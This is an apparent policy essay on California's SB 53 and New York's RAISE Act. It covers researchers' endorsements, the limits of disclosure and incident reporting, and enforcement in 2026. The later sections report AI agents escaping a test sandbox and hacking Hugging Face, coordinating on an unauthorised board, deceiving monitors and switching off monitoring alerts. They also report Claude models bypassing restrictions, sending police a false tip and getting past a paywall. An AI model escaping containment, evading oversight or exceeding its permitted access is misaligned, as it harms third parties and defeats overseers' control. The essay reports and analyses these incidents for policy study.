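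Bores, by contrast, told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*) that he sent a first draft of RAISE to the major developers in August 2024, the month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. RAISE therefore did not begin as a retreat from a defeated liability bill, though Bores revised it several times after the veto in response to companies' comments.

Bores took New York's data security law as his model. It requires businesses to take reasonable precautions and report breaches, and lets the Attorney General sue those that don't take precautions. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he described a company that spends six months testing an AI model while its rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers and cuts its testing to three months, then to two, then to one. This is an argument for a minimum standard that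 every company must meet. Disclosure alone would fix the problem only if customers or investors punished the company that tested less.

Bores also told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". He was comparing a state law with the federal law he would have preferred, not defending weak laws over none. He was clearer about how strong laws should be when he told Tech Brew it would be a failure if RAISE were still the only standard in five or ten years. After Hochul signed the weakened version, he called SB 53 "merely a first step".

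### How endorsers reacted

The sponsors' reasons are well documented, but they are not the researchers' reasons. If Bengio and Hinton had backed disclosure reluctantly, they might have objected as even the disclosure bills were scaled back.

The two scientists endorsed SB 53 on 9 July 2025, a week before the committee added audits and two months before Senator Scott Wiener removed them, so the final law matched the bill they had supported on audits. It was weaker on whistleblowers. Both scientists had praised SB 1047's whistleblower protections in 2024, but in early September 2025 Wiener restricted SB 53's version to employees who manage the most serious risks. Neither scientist seems to have commented publicly on the change, and neither withdrew his support. Wiener's office quoted neither of them in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, for which it gathered new statements that month.

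It did quote Stuart Russell, who praised legislators for their thoughtfulness and urged Newsom to sign. Three of the four people who wrote the August 2024 letter therefore publicly backed SB 53, Russell after the cuts. Clark Barrett, co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, called the final bill "a positive step". Neither he nor Russell mentioned what Wiener had removed.

The complaints came from other early supporters. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that her group found the narrower protection "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". The outlet quoted no AI researcher who regretted supporting the bill.

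Much the same happened in New York. Three days after Hochul sent her draft, more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign RAISE as the legislature had passed it. Some had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which published their letter, made the same demand. Hinton and Bengio had both supported the original text, which banned risky releases, but there is no record of either protesting when Hochul deleted the ban.

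Their silence is hard to interpret. Some may have come to prefer disclosure and not minded losing the ban. Others may have been settling for what they could get, and kept quiet to avoid endangering a bill that still needed a signature. Some who had backed the campaign in July may simply not have been reading the amendments in December. Hochul signed only ten days after sending her draft, and most of the bargaining was private.

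### Whether the researchers gave up much

Researchers may have protested so little because SB 53 gave up little of what was in SB 1047. In August 2024 Senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" measure that wrote companies' existing promises into law, and he described SB 53 in nearly the same terms a year later. Bengio had written that SB 1047 relied on developers to assess their own risks, and that its requirements closely matched what many of them had promised at the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul. On this reading, both bills at their core required a company to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. MultiState thought the working group's principles, on which Wiener based SB 53, were surprisingly close to the final version of SB 1047.

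The researchers were also flexible about how to regulate. Within a year, Bengio and Hinton supported a duty of care that the Attorney General would enforce, a voluntary scheme (SB 813) that would give certified companies some protection from lawsuits, and mandatory disclosure. People who thought liability was essential would probably not have signed the letter supporting SB 813.

AI companies fought hard against SB 1047 and mostly tolerated SB 53, although both bills required them to publish and follow a safety plan. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 did not expose them to losing in court because their plan was not good enough.

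This view can also be tested against the August 2024 letter, in which Bengio and colleagues warned against removing SB 1047's "basic measures". They stressed four things, and SB 53 can be compared with each.

- **Safety testing.** SB 1047 would have required it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results. Wiener said on the podcast that a company with no safety policy could comply by admitting it, and that he expected embarrassment to deter this. The statute is stricter than that for large developers, which must publish a framework, though they decide what to promise in it.
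- **Whistleblower protection.** SB 53 kept it for far fewer people.
- **Accountability for reducing the risks.** SB 53 dropped the duty of care, and with it the state's power to sue over a poor safety plan.
- **Something firmer than voluntary promises.** SB 53 makes a company's published promises enforceable, which is a real gain over having no law. But the company can revise its framework as long as it publishes the change within 30 days. A developer that wanted to skip a test could apparently delete the test from its framework first.

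By the letter's standards, Wiener removed one basic measure and weakened others. SB 53 kept most of the paperwork in SB 1047, but the researchers still gave up a fair amount. They had written in 2024 that companies had "massive incentives" to neglect precautions, and a maximum penalty of $1 million does not change those incentives much.

The signers had also expected the mistake to become more obvious within a year. Thirteen months later Russell, one of the signers, urged Newsom to approve a bill without the duty of care. He may have decided that the duty mattered less than he had thought, or that half of SB 1047 was better than nothing. His short statement doesn't show which.

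### Three explanations that are easy to confuse

"The researchers moved from liability to disclosure" can mean three things. They may now prefer disclosure even if they could have liability. They may have kept the same ranking of policies but changed their estimate of what could pass. Or neither changed, and legislators put a different bill in front of them.

A change in how a researcher ranked liability and transparency would show when either policy was achievable. Someone who had come to think liability premature would decline to support a liability bill with good prospects, or would ask its sponsor to remove the duty of care. RAISE offered a partial test in 2025, because its June text let a court decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. Bores said in November that two of the "godfathers of AI" supported the details of the bill. If Hinton and Bengio had come to believe that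 courts were not ready for such judgments, they had good reason to say so about RAISE. But they may have liked the rest of the bill enough to overlook its ban on releasing such models.

The best evidence that their ranking changed is the SB 813 letter, published by Fathom, in which all four professors called the certification scheme the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Taken literally, that ranks it above SB 1047, which they had supported eight months earlier. But they were praising its ability to adapt as the technology changed, and the wording had to suit 21 signers. The letter also doesn't show what they thought of disclosure, since SB 813 was not mainly a disclosure bill.

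If researchers had changed their estimate of what could pass, they might say that they had expected Newsom to sign SB 1047 and that the veto had taught them liability could not pass. Or they might drop liability while Newsom was in office and return to it under a friendlier governor. Wiener fits this description closely. He said on the podcast that he had expected SB 1047 to be a "typical tech regulation bill" and that the scale of the fight surprised him. He then wrote a bill that he thought the governor would accept. Bengio, Hinton and Russell mentioned neither the veto nor any political calculation in their statements supporting SB 53.

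If the researchers' views stayed the same and only the bill changed, they would have supported almost any proposal that improved on existing law, without needing to judge its chances of passing. They would have backed strong and weak bills at the same time, used the same arguments for each, and spoken mostly when a sponsor was collecting endorsements. They did all of this. In the autumn of 2025 Hinton and Bengio supported both SB 53 and the much stronger June text of RAISE. Russell argued for three different remedies with the same complaint that AI rules compared unfavourably with those for sandwich shops. He made it in 2023, when he wanted companies to be legally liable, in the 2024 letter for SB 1047, and in September 2025 for SB 53.

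This last explanation fits the researchers best, though not by a wide margin. Only the sponsors are on record as settling for what could pass, which is the popular explanation for the researchers' support. Bengio or Hinton may have made the same calculation privately, and it would have been sensible. Their response to a new bill with a duty of care would help settle the question. If they opposed it or asked for disclosure instead, their ranking of the two approaches had changed. If they supported it only once a governor seemed willing to sign, they had been adjusting to the politics. If they supported it as soon as someone introduced it, whatever its chances, then in 2025 they had simply endorsed the bills that existed.

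## What supporters said the narrower laws could and could not do

Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported SB 53 but said little about how it would reduce the danger. The bills' sponsors and Anthropic explained this in more detail, and several of them were frank about what the laws left out.

### What disclosure was meant to achieve

Under SB 53, outsiders can compare a large developer's safety framework with the risk summaries it publishes for each new model. If a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and its next summary mentions no such test, a researcher can ask why or alert the Attorney General. Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at Berkeley, told Senator Scott Wiener's office that this information would help "surface signs of threats in a timely manner". The office also compared SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies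 to give their safety plans privately to a regulator. The California law requires less detail, but companies must publish it.

Supporters also wanted to give legal force to promises companies had already made. Bores told Transformer that developers had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House and were releasing models without public safety reports. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. In December 2025 the company added that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*).

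SB 53 makes a secret race to the bottom riskier, but a large developer can still weaken its framework openly. It must publish a justification, but that justification can be that a rival has done the same. The law would allow every cut in testing that Bores had warned about, provided that the company rewrote its framework each time.

Incident reports were supposed to give the state early warning. Wiener's office gave the example of a developer that catches its model lying about how well its safety controls work. If the lie materially increases the risk of catastrophe, the developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services, even though nobody has been hurt. Members of the public can report incidents too.

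Although legislators narrowed the definition of an incident, the state still receives reports of deceptive models and summaries of the risks from internal use. The San Francisco Public Press was therefore too harsh when it called the result "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". But a thief who steals a model's weights might wait months before using them, and the state might not learn of the theft until someone is injured.

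New York's sponsors had tried to avoid this gap. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told the Public Press that the sponsors considered a theft of weights by itself "enough of a red flag" to report. Hochul's office insisted on California's wording. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," Gounardes said, adding that he might come back to fix it.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. In an October 2025 podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Wiener said existing law protected employees only if they reported a violation of the law. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, according to the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, Bores and Gounardes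 proposed whistleblower protection as one of four duties for developers in New York, but it was later dropped.

Supporters also hoped that two large states could in effect set a national rule. When a developer posts its framework online to comply with California's law, people everywhere can read it. Wiener acknowledged on the podcast that a patchwork of 50 state laws would not be ideal, and wanted states to work together on consistent rules. In January 2026 Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation".

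### Limits that supporters admitted

Newsom had earlier been less enthusiastic, saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted the remark. The group called the law a good first step but did not want Congress to copy it and stop there.

Wiener said that SB 53 sets no safety standard. "It's not mandating what they have to do," he told the podcast's hosts. Some supporters considered this an advantage. In August 2025 Encode AI (2025), the other co-sponsors and about 30 other signers wrote to legislators that the bill required companies to be open about their own approaches rather than prescribing technical standards. Anthropic likewise preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047, though it wanted developers to describe their tests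 in more detail and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the missing standard was a serious defect. The group wrote that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the company finds that a model already in use poses one. The law also gives the state no emergency powers. Wiener was less blunt, but his description of the law implies the same.

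Gounardes, who had lost New York's stronger rule in negotiations with Hochul, told the San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the outcome but did not consider the conversation over.

Wiener's office said that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", which reassured companies but left victims to rely on ordinary negligence claims. Wiener sounded more regretful that private parties could not sue under the law. He said this made it a little harder to enforce, but that California's legislature rarely agrees to allow such lawsuits.

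Supporters also knew that few outsiders would check a company's claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected that, with the audits gone, the state would catch only fairly egregious violations. It pointed to bills in Illinois and Michigan that would require audits.

Wiener predicted "pretty good compliance" because so many people would be watching, but admitted that an abusive company might redact everything. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. An investigator could therefore check the redactions later, but would first need a reason to do so.

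The laws also cover only catastrophes involving the largest models. Wiener told Zeff that SB 53 was never meant to address every risk from AI. California's legislators wrote in the act's opening findings that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need further laws. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the act as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

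Some supporters were less careful. In a December 2025 letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group of New York parents told Hochul that RAISE would make a company hold back a model that encouraged minors to harm themselves. The bill's June text probably would not have required that, because it covered only much larger disasters.

### A vague framework, followed perfectly

The lack of a safety standard matters most when a company promises very little. Suppose a large developer publishes a framework with one or two sentences on each of the ten topics SB 53 lists. The developer promises that its safety team will assess each new model using whatever methods the team considers suitable, and that managers will then apply the safeguards they think appropriate.

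Before the next release, two employees spend an afternoon asking the model about dangerous pathogens. Some of its answers would help a novice make a weapon. The managers decide that the risk is acceptable and release the model with no added safeguards, and the company has still kept every promise in its framework.

SB 53 would still require the company to publish a summary of the assessment and its result, and to disclose that no outside evaluators took part. The company might redact the most alarming details on public safety grounds, but it could not claim that the model had passed extensive testing or was useless to someone building a weapon. Either claim could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The company would also have violated its framework by skipping the assessment.

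The Attorney General could argue that the document is too vague to count as a framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and requires it to describe how the company approaches each topic. A court might decide that a few general sentences are not enough.

Readers of the law disagree about how far that argument extends. Americans for Responsible Innovation believed that a company could in effect say it did "essentially nothing" because it considered the risks unimportant. The forum post's author thought that the law probably requires companies to be reasonably detailed, but that much would depend on how the state applied it. The wording gives the Attorney General a fair case against an almost empty framework, but SB 53 does not specify how much detail is enough.

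Even a win in court might not make anyone safer. The company could rewrite its framework to specify that two employees will spend one afternoon asking each model 20 questions, and that managers may release the model regardless of the answers. The new version would be precise and honest, and anyone could check whether the company followed it. But the test would be as weak as before, and SB 53 does not forbid weak tests.

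If one of the two testers is alarmed and writes to the Attorney General, SB 53 protects the tester from retaliation. The Attorney General can pass the report to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government. But SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General stop the release or seek a penalty for it, because the company has done what it promised.

A company that promises 40 tests and runs 39 has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, so it could be in greater legal danger than a less careful rival that promises an afternoon of testing and keeps that promise. Wiener was counting on public embarrassment to discourage companies from promising too little. Journalists and customers can compare the two frameworks and ask why one company tests so much less, but this works only if people read the frameworks and care about the difference.

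New York's amended law should do somewhat better. Because it requires detail, it would help against a vague plan, but not against one that promises in detail to do a single afternoon of testing. The June text of RAISE could have been used against both. It required a company's plan to describe "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", so the Attorney General could have argued that 20 questions were not enough.

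Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) made a similar criticism, saying SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent". It scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found partial or vague alignment. The scores partly reflect the choice of principles, which call for proven abilities and verified compliance, so a disclosure law without audits was bound to do badly. But the same gap is the main problem with the vague framework, because the public learns what the company intends to do but not whether it is enough.

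### Industry's case against RAISE

The word "reasonable", which would have let New York challenge a weak plan, was one of the industry's main complaints about RAISE. Five days after the bill passed, the trade association NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) called terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with almost unlimited uses. Hedger argued that no developer could foresee every misuse, so each would face heavy liability for other people's actions.

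The AI Alliance made much the same argument for open-source developers. It called RAISE's duties "unworkable" because developers would have to predict an indefinite range of uses they did not control. It expected the bill to effectively ban the release of large open models in New York, leaving the state's companies with more expensive or outdated ones.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, joined NetChoice, TechFreedom and several other groups in opposing an earlier draft that still required yearly audits. In R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, the groups called the draft's liability standard potentially "unmanageable" and asked why it exempted Empire AI, a state-backed university computing project, if the models were inherently dangerous.

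Bores answered the complaint about vagueness by citing New York's data security law, the model for RAISE. That law already relies on a standard of reasonableness, and the Attorney General has won cases under it. Bores noted in an opinion article for Transformer that Wall Street had not moved to Delaware as a result. Ranjit Singh of the research group Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted "reasonable", but that many laws have this problem.

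Hedger also compared AI developers to carmakers, which are not liable when a driver speeds. But a carmaker can be liable if its faulty brakes contribute to a crash, even if the driver was speeding. RAISE also addressed part of the objection by setting a demanding test of causation for crimes committed with a model.

The open-source objection is harder to answer. Once people have downloaded an open-source model, its developer cannot add safeguards to their copies or take them back. The law's purpose would have been to stop the release of such a model if it could help someone kill hundreds of people. But if developers could not tell which models a court would consider safe enough to release, they might also have withheld some that were.

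Safety advocates and industry groups were therefore arguing over the same few words. Hochul removed the provisions that contained them, which met most of the industry's objections to liability but allowed the weak frameworks that safety advocates complained about.

### Universities and law professors

According to Field, the AI Alliance's members included Dartmouth, Northeastern, Notre Dame and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania, as well as New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. On 23 November 2025, the alliance began running advertisements warning that RAISE would "stifle job growth". The advertisements may have reached more than two million people. Some of the universities also had links with AI companies. Northeastern, for example, had a partnership with Anthropic that gave 50,000 people across its campuses access to Claude.

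A university's membership in the alliance is weak evidence of what its researchers thought, and the alliance signed its June letter in its own name. Nadav Brandes, who has a laboratory at New York University, and Mark Nitzberg, of the Berkeley centre that Russell directs, both signed the August letter supporting SB 53.

Two law scholars raised more specific doubts when they interviewed Wiener for the podcast. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota thought that states could reasonably regulate data centres, or the use of AI in hiring and renting. But he asked whether Congress should set the rules for how companies build their most powerful models, since that affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California. Frazier asked how California could object when other states tried to apply their abortion laws beyond their borders, yet welcome the national effects of its own AI law.

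Wiener replied that SB 53 sets conditions for companies that do business in California, which is very different from imprisoning someone for helping a person from another state get an abortion. He agreed that Congress would ideally act, but did not expect it to. He noted that California had passed laws on data privacy and net neutrality in 2018, and that seven years later Congress still had not passed a law on either.

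Rozenshtein also asked whether SB 53 might violate the constitutional right to free speech by forcing companies to make statements. US courts generally allow governments to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures from businesses, but it is harder for them to compel opinions. Hedger had raised the same issue about RAISE, citing a 2024 ruling in which a federal appeals court objected to a California law that made businesses give their views on the potential harms of their websites.

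Rozenshtein suggested defending SB 53 on the grounds that it mostly requires companies to report what they have already done, and a company that has done nothing can say so. This defence depends on the weakness that safety advocates dislike most. If California required every developer to assess certain dangers and publish its conclusions, companies would have a better argument that the state was forcing them to express opinions. Wiener added that if safety disclosures were unconstitutional, the financial reports that companies file with federal regulators might be too.

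### Doubts about disclosure itself

Some critics believed that even a pure disclosure law would do harm. *More on SB 53*, an online commentary, predicted "box-checking governance, not better safety practices". It warned that people suing a company might obtain the internal reports and summaries the bill required, so the company's lawyers would word them as cautiously as possible. It proposed keeping these documents out of private lawsuits. That might encourage engineers to write more candidly, but it would take useful evidence away from victims.

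OpenAI warned legislators that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. CEQA is California's 1970 environmental law, which seemed simple but led to long legal battles over building projects. The comparison is weak because local groups and other private parties can sue under CEQA, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, a limit Wiener regretted. Legislators could still allow private lawsuits later, and Semafor reported that AI companies opposed the bill partly because they saw it as the start of a slippery slope.

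Commenters on the forum post worried instead that the ban on misleading statements might discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. The post's author replied that SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and risk assessments, so they cannot stay silent. But one commenter pointed out that companies don't have to discuss these risks in blog posts or interviews, where the safest legal advice may be to say nothing.

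## How the disclosure laws have worked so far

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Within seven months OpenAI, one of the companies the law regulates, lost control of hundreds of AI agents, and the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. State officials said the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California has announced no penalty under SB 53. Most of what the public knows about the attack came from the two companies, journalists and a lawsuit that the state filed under older laws.

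### Frameworks and official figures

Large developers must post their safety frameworks on their own websites but do not have to file them with the state, so there is no official count of how many have complied. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks before 2026. In the law's opening findings, which appear in part on the California Office of Emergency Services web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, legislators acknowledged that major developers already did this voluntarily but complained that some companies reported inconsistently or too little. SB 53 therefore did little to bring frameworks into existence, but since January 2026 a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own.

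In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for at that level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Up to this point, public checking had worked much as SB 53's supporters hoped, because an outsider had compared a promise with a release and objected. But OpenAI was interpreting a promise it had written itself, and there is no public sign that the Attorney General stepped in to settle the question.

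No state agency is required to grade the frameworks. In November, ten months after the law took effect, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed how much detail the frameworks should contain among the choices facing California.

The number of critical safety incidents reported by developers is not public, and the reports are confidential. According to the National Law Review, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General will start publishing similar summaries of whistleblower reports. Under the statute, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, the office sends its summary to the Legislature and the Governor but must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so officials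 may have to remove a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which company an incident involved.

By now, large developers should also have sent the state several rounds of summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries are confidential too, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the kind of testing that went wrong in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

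In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to California's lawsuit (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

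OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. It said it learned of it days later from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and misusing other organisations' resources.

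### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considers the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. That is clearly right for three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stolen model weights and loss of control, count only if they cause death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Nobody was killed or injured in the attack. The third kind is a catastrophe, and the damage was nowhere near the $1 billion needed to qualify.

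The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, is harder to dismiss. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The agents got around OpenAI's controls. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says they also coordinated through an unauthorised message board. But a model can escape through a weak barrier without deceiving anyone. The law also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that an attack reaching five datasets did not meet that standard.

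Bonta has since made allegations that fit poorly with the state's earlier position. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes his claim in the lawsuit that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This describes the models in general, not necessarily the July agents. Boone also writes that OpenAI reported in October that it had discovered that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That looks closer to the fourth kind of incident than the Hugging Face attack does, especially if it happened during ordinary work. Whether OpenAI reported it to the emergency office is not public.

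SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack. Its definition of a safety incident included either a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have had 72 hours after learning of the attack to tell the Attorney General. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill, and the texts support him on this point. But a report would not have stopped the attack, which was over before OpenAI knew about it. An earlier warning would have depended on OpenAI noticing the previous escapes.

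In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" instead of defending the threshold (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### What the public learned

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and published a longer report on 26 August. No public record shows whether or when it also sent a report to the emergency office. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI said on 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations that its models had got past their security controls or otherwise affected their websites or services. If the state read SB 53's threshold correctly, the law required none of these disclosures. SB 53 requires reports to the state but doesn't require developers to warn the organisations that a model attacks, so victims may depend on the developer's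 goodwill, their own security staff or other laws to find out.

Voluntary disclosure revealed a good deal, but OpenAI chose what to include. OpenAI said that the July incident had not affected customer data. It presumably meant its own customers' data, because Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed data in five of its customers' datasets. The larger gap is in the number of incidents. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. By that count, the public had not heard about at least 50. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't check without descriptions.

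The higher figure came out because the state investigated. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI calls its response "extensive and transparent", and told Boone that it had published technical and independent reports and would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

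SB 53 may still have influenced OpenAI internally, because its ban on misleading statements gave the company's lawyers a reason to check the public account. But there is no direct evidence that the law changed what OpenAI published. The company also had another reason to be accurate, since a victim and many journalists could have contradicted it.

### Anthropic's actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

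In one July case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In another case, which the press reported later in October, Claude got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote-count data. Four non-profit groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, cited both cases in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

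Neither case seems to meet SB 53's definition. Nobody was physically hurt, misleading a police force or getting past a website's paywall is different from deceiving Anthropic to escape its controls, and a false tip is much less serious than a catastrophe. A reasonable argument for leaving such events out is that an emergency office that received reports of every odd action by every agent would struggle to find the serious ones. The California working group wanted a short list at first for the same reason, but it also wanted the list to grow, and under SB 53 only the Legislature can extend it. Leaving out these smaller failures might deprive officials of a warning before a larger one.

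### The lawsuits

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the complaint cites two older California laws and not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law covers public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with rights shared by a community. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

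Two of Bonta's allegations resemble violations of SB 53: that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and that it misled the public about its safeguards. But SB 53 requires a company to comply only with its framework, which may not include an internal rule about monitoring tests. The law's ban on misleading statements covers claims about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, but not every claim about security. Bonta may also be able to use SB 53 indirectly, since the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

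The older laws offer better remedies than SB 53, which provides only for penalties. Under them, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. But the fines could be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta is suing two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might instead count each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, which could make the total far larger.

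OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's report supports the point that OpenAI is not alone. But it doesn't rebut the more specific claim that OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and a company should be watching for a danger the whole industry knows about.

The four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies that November, also under the Unfair Competition Law, and asked for court orders instead of money. The older law allowed them to sue, which SB 53 does not. Legal scholars had expected published safety information to help people suing AI companies. The groups do quote the companies' own words against them, but the opening of their complaint draws on interviews, blog posts, a research paper and a filing Anthropic made to sell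 shares, none of which was a disclosure under SB 53.

Courts have not ruled on either lawsuit. If Bonta wins, California will have obtained a court order over unsafe testing without the duty of care in SB 1047. But the order will have come only after an attack, and California will have had to persuade a judge to apply broad laws that predate frontier AI to a kind of harm legislators did not have in mind when they wrote them.

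### New York's preparations

New York has had time to watch California's first year. The state's new AI oversight office is Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced that the office's first full-time employee would be its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office will publish yearly reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to RAISE.

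The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. Developers' duties begin on 1 January 2027 and include quarterly risk assessments from large developers. Incident reports will be exempt from public-records requests, so New Yorkers will depend on the office's own reports for an overall picture of incidents.

New York copied California's definition of an incident, so if California was right that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, New York's 72-hour deadline would not have applied to it. New York can respond faster, however, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements without waiting for legislators. How much DIGIT uses that power may depend on its staff, and it hired its first full-time employee only about three months before enforcement was due to start.

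New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. Workers who use it will have to rely on laws other than RAISE if their employer retaliates.

### Which promised benefits have appeared

Supporters hoped that California's law would become a model for other states, and it has. New York adopted most of it, and Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a growing consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. Illinois added the third-party audits that California had dropped, so California's law did not prevent a stronger one elsewhere. This is modest evidence that disclosure laws can lead to stronger rules. It doesn't show that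 the rules make models safer, and New York's experience shows that states can copy a weak definition along with the rest of a law.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey that compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument is sensible for rules about how to test a model, but a disclosure law also needs a fixed rule about what to disclose. SB 53's rule was out of date by July because it defined serious incidents mostly by deaths and injuries. The first widely known case of AI agents escaping and attacking another company involved neither.

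Early warning is therefore the benefit with the most evidence against it. The emergency office may have received useful reports that nobody else has seen, and the summaries due by January 2027 will give some idea of how many. A low number will be hard to interpret, since it could mean that little went wrong, that developers failed to notice or report what did, or that the definition was too narrow. Ziosi and the other Carnegie researchers called SB 53 a "critical first step", but wrote that California still had to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents. Their criticism carries some weight because they had little reason to be hard on the law. One of them, Cuéllar, had helped lead the working group behind it and has since moved to Anthropic.

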